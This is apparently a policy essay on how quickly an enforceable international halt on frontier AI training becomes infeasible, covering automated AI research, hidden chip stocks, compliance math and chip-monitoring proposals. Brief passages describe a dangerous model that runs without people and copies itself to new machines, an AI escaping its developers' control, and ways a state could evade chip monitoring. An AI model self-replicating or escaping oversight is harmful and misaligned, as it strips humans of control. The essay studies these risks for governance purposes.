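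Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could support another interpretation, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make that harder to believe.

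METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same work. The pilot randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models rather than people with and without AI, and it used a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best. The result still suggests that a newer model can make a person nearly twice as fast within a few model releases.

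### Research without researchers

If these trends continue, a research ban will lose its best source of leverage, the human experts that a secret project now needs in addition to chips. Scher notes that once AI can do the research, such a project will need only chips. Governments can interview scientists and offer informants money or asylum, but a project that needs no staff has nobody to interview or recruit as an informant.

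Hidden research teams would also be cheap. A single B300 server running K3 could run 64 automated researchers around the clock for about $1,300 a day, roughly half of what the median OpenAI researcher uses. K3 is weaker than the models behind OpenAI's figures, and the researchers would need more chips for experiments. But the next open-weight models will be better at research, and governments couldn't recall those either.

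Scher points out that monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so inspectors could scan everything an AI system does on a registered chip for signs of banned research. They could also allow those chips to run only approved models. But these checks don't reach unregistered chips, which are the ones a secret project would use.

Governments could act earlier by keeping research skills out of new models. Scher gives the example of capping computer code at 5% of a model's training text and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a skill, since better prompting or a little extra training may bring it out. Lifland and colleagues instead propose letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, with auditors checking which models they use. That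 would suit a slowdown better than a halt, because research could still advance.

The greatest threat to a compute cap is that automated AI research could speed itself up even without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) analyze this possibility with a simple economic model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Better software yields more and better automated researchers, who improve the software further, but each new improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles software quality, and slows if it less than doubles it. From past data on software progress and the growing number of researchers, Eth and Davidson judged that acceleration was more likely, and that dramatically better systems could follow within months on fixed hardware. Limits based on compute would then quickly become outdated.

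The past data come from a period when compute was also growing, so they can't show how research would go without that growth. In November 2026, Davidson (2026) revisited the question in *Updates from METR report*. Anthropic's doubled pace ruled out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would block almost any speed-up from extra labor. Davidson still thought compute might become the limit later, especially if the most important methods work only at larger scales. Under a halt, a hidden group would reach this limit far sooner than Anthropic because it would have far fewer chips, but its research could still go faster than inspectors expected from its headcount.

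### Counting developers

The number of developers who can train large models is hard to establish because companies increasingly keep their training compute secret. The table lists developers by the year their first model above each threshold appeared, according to published figures and outside estimates, mostly Epoch AI's. The table's counts are minimums.

| Year | First model above 10^25 FLOP | First model above 10^26 FLOP |
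|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Google | None known |
| 2024 | Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral | None known |
| 2025 | No reliable count | xAI, OpenAI |

By the end of 2024, at least seven organizations in the United States and France had passed the lower threshold. In 2025, only American organizations seem to have passed the higher one.

These counts leave out many of the developers who matter most for a halt, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose training runs of known size all used less than 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot may have passed 10^25 FLOP with K3. Doing so would have taken about 16 trillion tokens of training text, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. A count based on capability would include at least these three companies and Z.ai, which would add China as a third country.

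Money alone would exclude few others. Hyperstack's price for K3 implies about $2 an hour for each H100. At that price, and at the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty, renting the hardware for a final training run costs roughly this much:

| Training FLOP | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 280,000 | $0.6 million |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| 10^26 | 28 million | $56 million |
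| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 140 million | $280 million |

Thousands of companies and universities could pay for the run in the table's first row, and hundreds of organizations could pay for the one in the second. They would still need staff, data and many trial runs, and without good methods they would waste much of their compute. OpenAI's projected 2025 budget for research compute was many times the cost of any single run in the table. There are far fewer capable developers than organizations that could afford the chips, but the gap narrows as know-how spreads.

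### Why the number matters

The effect on enforcement follows from a simple sum. If each of n developers complies with a halt with probability 0.95, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them comply is:

0.95^n

| Developers (n) | All comply, if decisions are independent | All comply, if compliance depends on a shared regime | Compliance each needs for a 90% chance that all comply |
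|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 92% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 54% | 99.8% |

A violation is unlikely with two developers but more likely than not with 20, even if each developer is just as trustworthy. The last column, which also assumes independence, shows how likely each developer must be to comply for the halt to hold. With 50 developers, each must be almost certain to comply.

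Independence is a poor assumption, however, because developers face the same inspectors, penalties and news, and so would tend to comply or cheat together. The third column gives an example that assumes a 90% chance that the treaty works, in which case each developer has a 99% chance of complying, and a 10% chance that it loses credibility, in which case each has a 59% chance. Each developer's overall chance of complying is still 95%, but the chance that 20 developers all comply rises from 36% to 74%. If all developers made the same choice, the chance that they all comply would be 95% for any number of developers.

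Shared decisions make total compliance more likely, but they also make failure worse. When the treaty in the example loses credibility, about eight of the 20 developers cheat in the same period, and inspectors have to deal with all of them at once. A developer who sees others cheating may also decide to join in.

The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally likely to comply. A company in San Francisco with a known address is very unlikely to run a large secret project for long, while a government with its own security service might succeed. If nineteen developers each comply with probability 0.999 and one complies with probability 0.5, the chance of full compliance is only 49%, almost entirely because of the one. Inspectors can also reduce the harm from cheating. If they stop four out of five violations in time, a developer that complies with probability 0.95 has a 0.99 probability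 of doing no harm. Better enforcement can therefore offset a growing number of developers, as long as inspectors keep finding the new ones.

### Followers and leaders

Better methods help both small developers and large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given capability costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, so developers with the largest budgets stay ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for training data.

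Suppose that a capability costs $280 million to train today, about what it would cost to rent the chips to train Grok 4. The table shows when developers with smaller budgets could afford it if the cost falls 4× or 13× a year. These rates combine the slower and faster estimates of software progress with the effect of cheaper chips.

| Budget | Can afford it at 4× a year | Can afford it at 13× a year |
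|---|---|---|
| $280 million | Now | Now |
| $20 million | After 1.9 years | After 1 year |
| $1 million | After 4.1 years | After 2.2 years |

By the time a developer with $20 million can match what the largest developer first did with $280 million, the largest can do 14 times as much effective training for the same $280 million. Normally this gives some protection. The leaders encounter a dangerous capability first, so they and their governments have time to prepare, and they have stronger models for defense when the followers reach the same capability.

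A halt changes this balance. The cap stops the largest developers from using better methods to build stronger models, while the cost of matching their existing models keeps falling for everyone else. A follower who ignored the cap could therefore eventually overtake the leaders. Inspections would then have to provide the protection that the lead had provided. A successful ban on research would slow the followers as well.

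Even without a halt, the leaders' advantage may shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this argument on diminishing returns. They use a scaling law that gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, for a training compute of C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Each doubling of compute closes about a tenth of the remaining distance to it, so each gain is smaller than the last. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year). The formula then gives these results.

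| Years | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

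The argument implicitly assumes that the small developer gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If leaders keep their methods secret, and their own AI systems find new ones faster than outsiders can, the small developer falls behind on the factor that matters most in the model. The floor is also uncertain. It represents the limit of learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by solving problems or from text written by other models. Small differences in loss may also matter a great deal in long tasks, where one error spoils the result, or in direct competition.

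The evidence from real models is mixed. The gap in test scores had shrunk between the best models at any price and models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, but it was constant or growing between the best models and small ones. The first comparison measures what people can cheaply run and the second, roughly, what they can cheaply train. For a halt, this supports the concern about running existing models more strongly than the concern about new developers.

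### Rising costs at the frontier

The number of developers at the very front may fall while the number who can match last year's models rises, because only a handful of companies can keep up with spending on the largest runs. If that spending keeps growing 3.6× a year, a $280 million run will be followed by a $1 billion run a year later and a $3.6 billion run the year after. Scaling01 reports rumors that Mythos has about 10 trillion weights and writes that SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of that size, more than three times as large as K3. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year in July 2026, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

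Chinese developers are also constrained because many of their best chips are foreign or in foreign data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington judges the effect of US rules. If the estimate is right, other countries could cut the release pace of one of the strongest developers outside the United States by about half by ending its access to these chips.

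That dependence makes a halt easier to enforce in the short run, but it gives Chinese companies a strong reason to replace rented chips with Huawei's and to find methods that need less compute. If Moonshot's researchers lost the chips, they would keep their knowledge and could use it on whatever hardware they obtained next.

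## How fast the window closes

Chips, methods and skilled people are all spreading, and Barnett combined these trends into one argument in a 2026 paper for a workshop on technical AI governance. The argument has five premises:

1. A halt works by controlling large training runs.
2. The compute needed to train a dangerous model falls every year.
3. Unmonitored compute grows every year.
4. Nothing equally strong makes enforcement easier over time.
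5. Some of these changes are irreversible.

If all five premises are true, each year of delay makes a halt more expensive and more intrusive, until no government could enforce one. The evidence is strongest for falling training requirements. It is weakest for the premise that nothing counteracts these trends, which is also the premise governments could do the most to make false.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

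Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict AI development enough if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk. The paper takes MIRI's draft treaty as the kind of regime they would need, lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable, and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| What would fail | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
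|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners subvert chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new chip production | |
| The training cap | | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | Better algorithms; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Prevention of dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run by itself |
| Political support | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

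A model counts as dangerous here if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would qualify even if it could not hurt anyone directly, so OpenAI would probably cross Barnett's threshold if it met its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Barnett also traces how one failure can lead to another. Six of the seven failures in the table's first two rows could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to undo, so losing track of chips is worse than its own rating. The seventh, failed restrictions on research, could do so indirectly by allowing better algorithms, new paradigms or advances in distributed training. Even a reversible failure can have serious consequences. If governments stopped trusting chip monitors, they might demand to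 see every job on every chip. As a last resort they could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use existing models either.

These ratings are the judgment of one researcher, Barnett, who attaches no dates or probabilities to them. They still fit the evidence on the separate trends fairly well. Nobody can unpublish a training method or recall a file from thousands of disks, but unregistered chips eventually wear out. Three of the five political failures are reversible, which matters because politics is what blocks a halt today.

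### How one event could end it

A halt that controls large training runs has much more leverage over future models than over existing ones. Hidden chips and training methods that need less compute would weaken that leverage gradually, but a single dangerous model could remove most of it at once.

Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights across chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Barnett adds that a developer who wanted to keep a copy could extract one from secured hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Other governments would therefore have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

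The worst case on Barnett's list is a dangerous model that can run without people, obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines. In a report, the US research organization RAND considered responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Barnett doubts that even these would work, partly because some data centers have shielding.

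No trend line predicts when a developer will train such a model. Estimates of how long the window will stay open therefore account only for gradual changes, and a sudden event could close it sooner than any of them suggest.

### Combining the trends

Falling requirements and growing hidden compute reduce the same safety margin. Let K be the compute needed to train a dangerous model, divided by the compute that the best-equipped unmonitored actor could put into one run. If K is 1,000, that actor has a thousandth of what it needs. Let a be the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and h the factor by which the actor's compute grows. After t years the margin is:

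K / (a × h)^t

The gap closes when this reaches 1. Using natural logarithms (ln), that happens after:

t = ln K / (ln a + ln h) years

Nobody knows K, because it depends on how much compute a dangerous model would take, which no one can calculate, and on how many chips someone has hidden. The table's inputs are illustrative.

| Case | a | h | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
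| No halt, fast trends | 10 | 2 | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| No halt, slower trends | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 8.5 years |
| Halt that slows research and stops hidden stocks growing | 1.2 | 1 | 13 years | 38 years | 63 years |
| The same halt, with hidden chips wearing out | 1.2 | 0.8 | Never | Never | Never |

The 10 comes from Ho's best guess for software progress, and the 3 comes from the older estimates. As chips became cheaper, a secret buyer with a fixed yearly budget would get about 1.3 times as much compute each year, and one with a growing budget might get 2 times as much. An h of 0.8 means that about half of the hidden chips fail every three years. The 1.2 is a guess about how well a ban on research would work, and no government has tried one.

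Without a halt, the rates matter much more than K. A 100-fold error in K moves the date by a year and a half in the fast case and three and a half years in the slower one, but by 25 years during a successful halt. Finding hidden chips is therefore worth far more once research has slowed. If inspectors found nine-tenths of a cheater's chips, they would gain nine months at the fast rates and almost 13 years under the halt in the third row.

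In the last row, the gap never closes because a × h is below 1. With h at 0.8, that happens only if the requirement falls by less than 1.25× a year. Even the slowest estimates of software progress at a fixed scale are higher, at about 1.6× a year. With a at 1.6, h at 0.8 and K at 1,000, the gap would close after 28 years.

### What a year of delay costs

Delay is harmful mainly because the margin shrinks faster before a halt than during one. Each year that governments wait uses up margin that would have lasted more than a year under a halt. The next table starts from a K of 1,000 and assumes that the halt holds a at 1.2 and h at 1.

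| Halt begins | How long it lasts after slower trends (a = 3, h = 1.3) | How long it lasts after fast trends (a = 10, h = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 38 years | 38 years |
| In 1 year | 30 years | 21 years |
| In 2 years | 23 years | 5 years |
| In 3 years | 15 years | Too late |
| In 4 years | 8 years | Too late |
| In 5 years | 7 months | Too late |

Each year of waiting shortens the halt by about seven and a half years at the slower rates, and by about sixteen at the fast ones. This is a strong argument for acting soon, but it depends on an effective ban on research. If a ban only cut software progress to 2× a year, a halt that began now would last 10 years, and each year of waiting at the slower rates would shorten it by two. If the ban had no effect and software progress stayed at 3× a year, the halt would last about six years, and waiting a year would shorten it by little more than a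 year.

The calculation also assumes that the hidden actor learns the newest methods as soon as anyone finds them. Under a halt that kept research secret, the actor might have to use older ones. However, automated AI research could raise *a*, and a new approach to AI could cut the requirement in one step.

### Who is hiding the chips

K depends on how many chips a potential cheater has hidden. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s, running for a year at the speed the draft treaty assumes, would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, K would be 1,000 for that cluster's owner. It would be 10 for someone with 10,000 hidden chips and 1 for someone with 100,000, so in that last case the window would already have closed.

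Governments may be able to hide facilities with tens of thousands of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify limits on AI hardware, concludes that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to conceal them. Detection gets much worse below that size. If the owner actively hid the site, inspectors could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic, rating clusters of 10,000 as probably fairly easy to find and clusters of 100,000 as easy. The two assessments may differ mainly because they assume different levels of effort by a state to hide its chips.

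Running 100,000 H100s for a year would provide about six times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. Physical searches may therefore never have been enough against a determined state, and a treaty would have to rely on records of chip sales, informants and intelligence. The window is probably much wider for companies and criminal groups, which can't control a power grid or silence local officials.

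A state could also cheat with declared chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both sides report their compute and inspectors audit the data centers. Both sides keep adding chips while they comply, so a side that secretly resumed training could reach the frozen frontier sooner each year. Inspectors would have to detect violations faster every year. Governments could avoid this by limiting new chips as well as training, but that would make a halt much more expensive.

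### Better monitoring

Three developments could reopen the window: better chip monitoring, larger data centers and growing concern about AI. Chip monitoring could help the most, and Congress is already considering a modest version. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted to unauthorized places. Rehman (2026) reported in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December 2026.

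In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

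As drafted, the bill would help a halt only a little. It would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include signals from the chip, audits and statements by the company. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the audits are only "periodic", so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors came. Rehman also notes that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The rule covers chips that leave the United States, but most of the world's AI compute stays there. The bill would still give governments experience in tracking chips after sale, a capability that export controls now lack.

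Under a treaty between rivals, inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. These include counters that record a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of what happened in a training run, and chips that stop working without a valid license.

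One design for a license check would scatter 10,000 security blocks across a chip. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari thinks they would need to be larger once engineers add defenses against tampering. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the check on any single chip, but altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Ansari thinks a backdoor inserted at the factory is the more serious threat, and argues that the realistic goal is hardware on which tampering leaves evidence.

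Software that identifies training from a cluster's power use and network traffic is closer to being ready. In cooperative data centers, it has recognized training jobs with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than the window in either no-halt case with a K of 1,000. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5× a year and the first chips with counters shipped at the start of 2029, about 310 million H100-equivalents without counters would already exist.

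### Inspectors instead of inventions

Governments may not need to wait for this hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside the staff and have read-only access to messages, code, experiment logs and computing records. Most AI companies already record much of this, including employees' screens and keystrokes, for their own purposes.

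People inside a company could see things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether a team is letting AI agents design the next model or which skills a training dataset targets. One objection is that rivals would learn each other's trade secrets, but according to the article, both governments can already steal them through insiders and cyberattacks. That may be true, but a government that tolerates some theft might still refuse to hand over every secret.

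Inspectors in known companies would not find a secret laboratory. To find one, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This works well for chips that inspectors follow from the factory but badly for chips already smuggled or resold. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies finding hidden capacity as the part of verification most likely to fail as limits on cluster size get lower. Inspection by people is therefore a good reason to doubt that a halt must wait for new technology, but it only partly addresses the growth of unmonitored compute.

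The growth of the largest data centers makes the leading companies easier to watch, but it helps less against a cheater, who can use a much smaller site.

### Growing concern

Official concern has grown quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call while policymakers remained divided. At the United Nations that month, President Trump rejected global control of AI, but the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

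Most of this concern is about slowing development, not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that safe development is possible. A halt would hurt the company he runs, but his position is common among people who want a slowdown.

Concern about AI could still change what governments are able to do. Audits, chip registers and inspectors inside companies would help enforce either a slowdown or a halt, and Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as stopping it. If governments build that infrastructure to slow or steer AI, a halt becomes easier to enforce even though nobody has agreed to one.

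Other pressures make a halt harder. As more businesses, armies and private individuals come to depend on AI, restrictions will become more disruptive. Investors have committed money to data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. Barnett expects AI companies to use their growing wealth, and perhaps their own models, to lobby against restraint. A conflict between the United States and China could end any prospect of inspections, no matter how worried both governments were about AI.

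### Points of no return

Barnett argues that governments will not be able to see a point of no return before they pass it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

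Since K is unknown, suppose it could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. At the slower rates, the formula then implies that the window would close between 1.7 and 8.5 years from now. After the first 1.7 years, each further year of delay would add about 15 percentage points to the chance that it had already closed. At the fast rates, the window would close between 0.8 and 3.8 years from now, and each year of delay after the first 0.8 would add about 33 points. On these assumptions, governments could not choose a safe date to wait for, because the chance of failure would keep rising as they waited.

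This reasoning doesn't show that governments should halt AI development now. If no one can see the point of no return, it could be decades away or already past. How far governments should go to avoid passing it depends on how burdensome early action would be. Barnett recognizes this and recommends measures that would impose a small burden compared with a halt.

Governments can also watch for warning signs by estimating how many chips have gone missing, testing the best open-weight models for dangerous skills and measuring how much of AI research is automated. These measurements could narrow the range of K or show that the rates had changed, though they would not reveal the exact point. Without them, a government would learn that the rates had changed only from the consequences.

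### What to do about a closing window

People who accept much of this evidence still disagree about how to respond. Barnett wants governments to prepare now and decide about a halt later. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

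The group has also worked on ways to slow American companies before any treaty exists. Lifland and colleagues start with a simple pause that would last until better rules were ready. After that, companies might have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. In the most ambitious option, independent assessors would enforce a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and nobody can yet measure such risks reliably.

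Estimates suggest that mild measures would gain little time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that auditors verify the figures, and that the government limit the share used to improve capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. They think this is probably too little and would use the year to set up a lasting regime.

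Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of such research by about two months. The estimate comes from his group's own model and has a wide range. If it is roughly right, domestic measures can't replace an international agreement, but they could give governments time to negotiate one.

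Slowing down at home also risks losing to China, though perhaps less than many officials assume. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Forethought's Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can do both because its main advantage is not a research lead of a few months but having about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead that would last for years.

### The dangers of restraint

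Restraint could do harm even if it worked. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports "building the brakes" so that governments could slow or stop AI if the evidence of danger grew. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of the company, takes the closing window seriously because algorithms are harder to police than chips, and better algorithms make any chips that escape control more powerful.

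Carlsmith worries most that an international regime strong enough to restrain AI would concentrate power. The regime would be harder to run if it also approved new models once they were safe, because it would have to evaluate them, which might require countries to share their algorithms and other secrets. Poorly designed restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage or cause a political backlash that reduces support for safety.

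Another danger is an overhang, meaning progress that builds up during a halt and arrives suddenly when the halt ends. If monitored data centers doubled their chips every year for three years, a developer allowed to resume could immediately train with eight times as much compute. Society would have three years to prepare but would then face several years' worth of change at once.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks problems of this kind rule out a halt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and would instead combine safety tests, speed limits and limits on inputs. In a reply published with *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, an essay that criticizes Leicht's earlier writing, Leicht argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and scatter some of the chips. In Leicht's view, people would still pursue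 advanced AI because they now know it is possible, and some might choose methods that need fewer chips and are harder to detect.

That prediction matters because a halt is supposed to work by controlling large training runs. A long halt could make a compute cap obsolete by encouraging people to find ways around it. The critical essay argues that a pause is meant to improve the situation in the meantime, and that the speed-up from automating AI research would be much larger than any overhang. Both sides are guessing about approaches nobody has found yet. The draft treaty's limits on research would cover those approaches in principle, but the evidence on small experiments suggests that a team with few chips would be hard to catch.

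Supporters of a halt nevertheless have a reason to prepare, because Leicht expects Congress or the president to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. If no careful method is ready, they may shut down a company or two or ban new models. That would cause the disruption of a halt without the inspections that might make it last.

### The view that control has already failed

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that there is much of a window for an enforceable halt. Their essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the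 best models within months.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect any system that limits access to AI to need constant tightening. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could still break the system, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus instead on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. For example, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully.

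The case that a halt gets harder each year is strong for capabilities that already exist, because model weights have been released, retraining is cheap and open models lag the leaders by only months. The case is weaker for a cap on new training, which depends on advanced chips. Chips are harder to control than uranium, but very few companies can make the best ones. Followers also catch up within months partly because leaders show them what is possible and sell them access to strong models. A halt that stopped the leaders would remove some of that help.

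Kapoor and Narayanan are also concerned mainly with people who misuse AI, and resilience makes most sense against that threat. Screening DNA orders, for example, would not restore control over a system that had escaped its developers. Someone can therefore accept everything they say about cyberattacks and still want a halt because loss of control seems likely, though anyone who thinks it very unlikely has little reason to support a halt, even if one is getting harder to enforce.

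### Measures that would keep the option open

Several measures would make a later halt easier without committing anyone to it. The most urgent is a register of chips, because the untracked stock is growing quickly. Barnett recommends finding existing stockpiles, enforcing export controls and requiring new chips to verify their location in order to work. The location check would have to stay on at all times, because it would prove nothing if owners could switch it off. Rehman proposes inspections at random or with very short notice, a change that would cost almost nothing.

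Barnett would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. This would keep hardware where inspectors can find it, but it would give a few companies more power over who can use AI. Governments that chose this approach would need rules guaranteeing access, especially for poorer countries that have few data centers.

Keeping chipmaking concentrated would make the register last longer. Barnett proposes allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. However, Ansari cites a study that found very strict export controls can speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips, so the exporters would lose their leverage sooner. Public funding for monitoring hardware does not have this drawback. That work takes five to eight years, so it needs to start well before anyone wants the result.

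Governments also need to know what the leading companies' models can do before the public finds out. Barnett suggests requiring companies to report on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. Barnett also suggests protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and stationing inspectors permanently at the companies, as at American nuclear plants. Reports on automated AI research would be especially useful, because such research could speed up every other trend. A government that received these reports could also stop a company from releasing dangerous weights, a step no later policy could undo.

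The remaining measure is diplomacy with China. Barnett proposes that the two countries exchange the locations of their main data centers and information about their most advanced models. They could start with the locations, which would reveal little because the largest sites are already visible from space.
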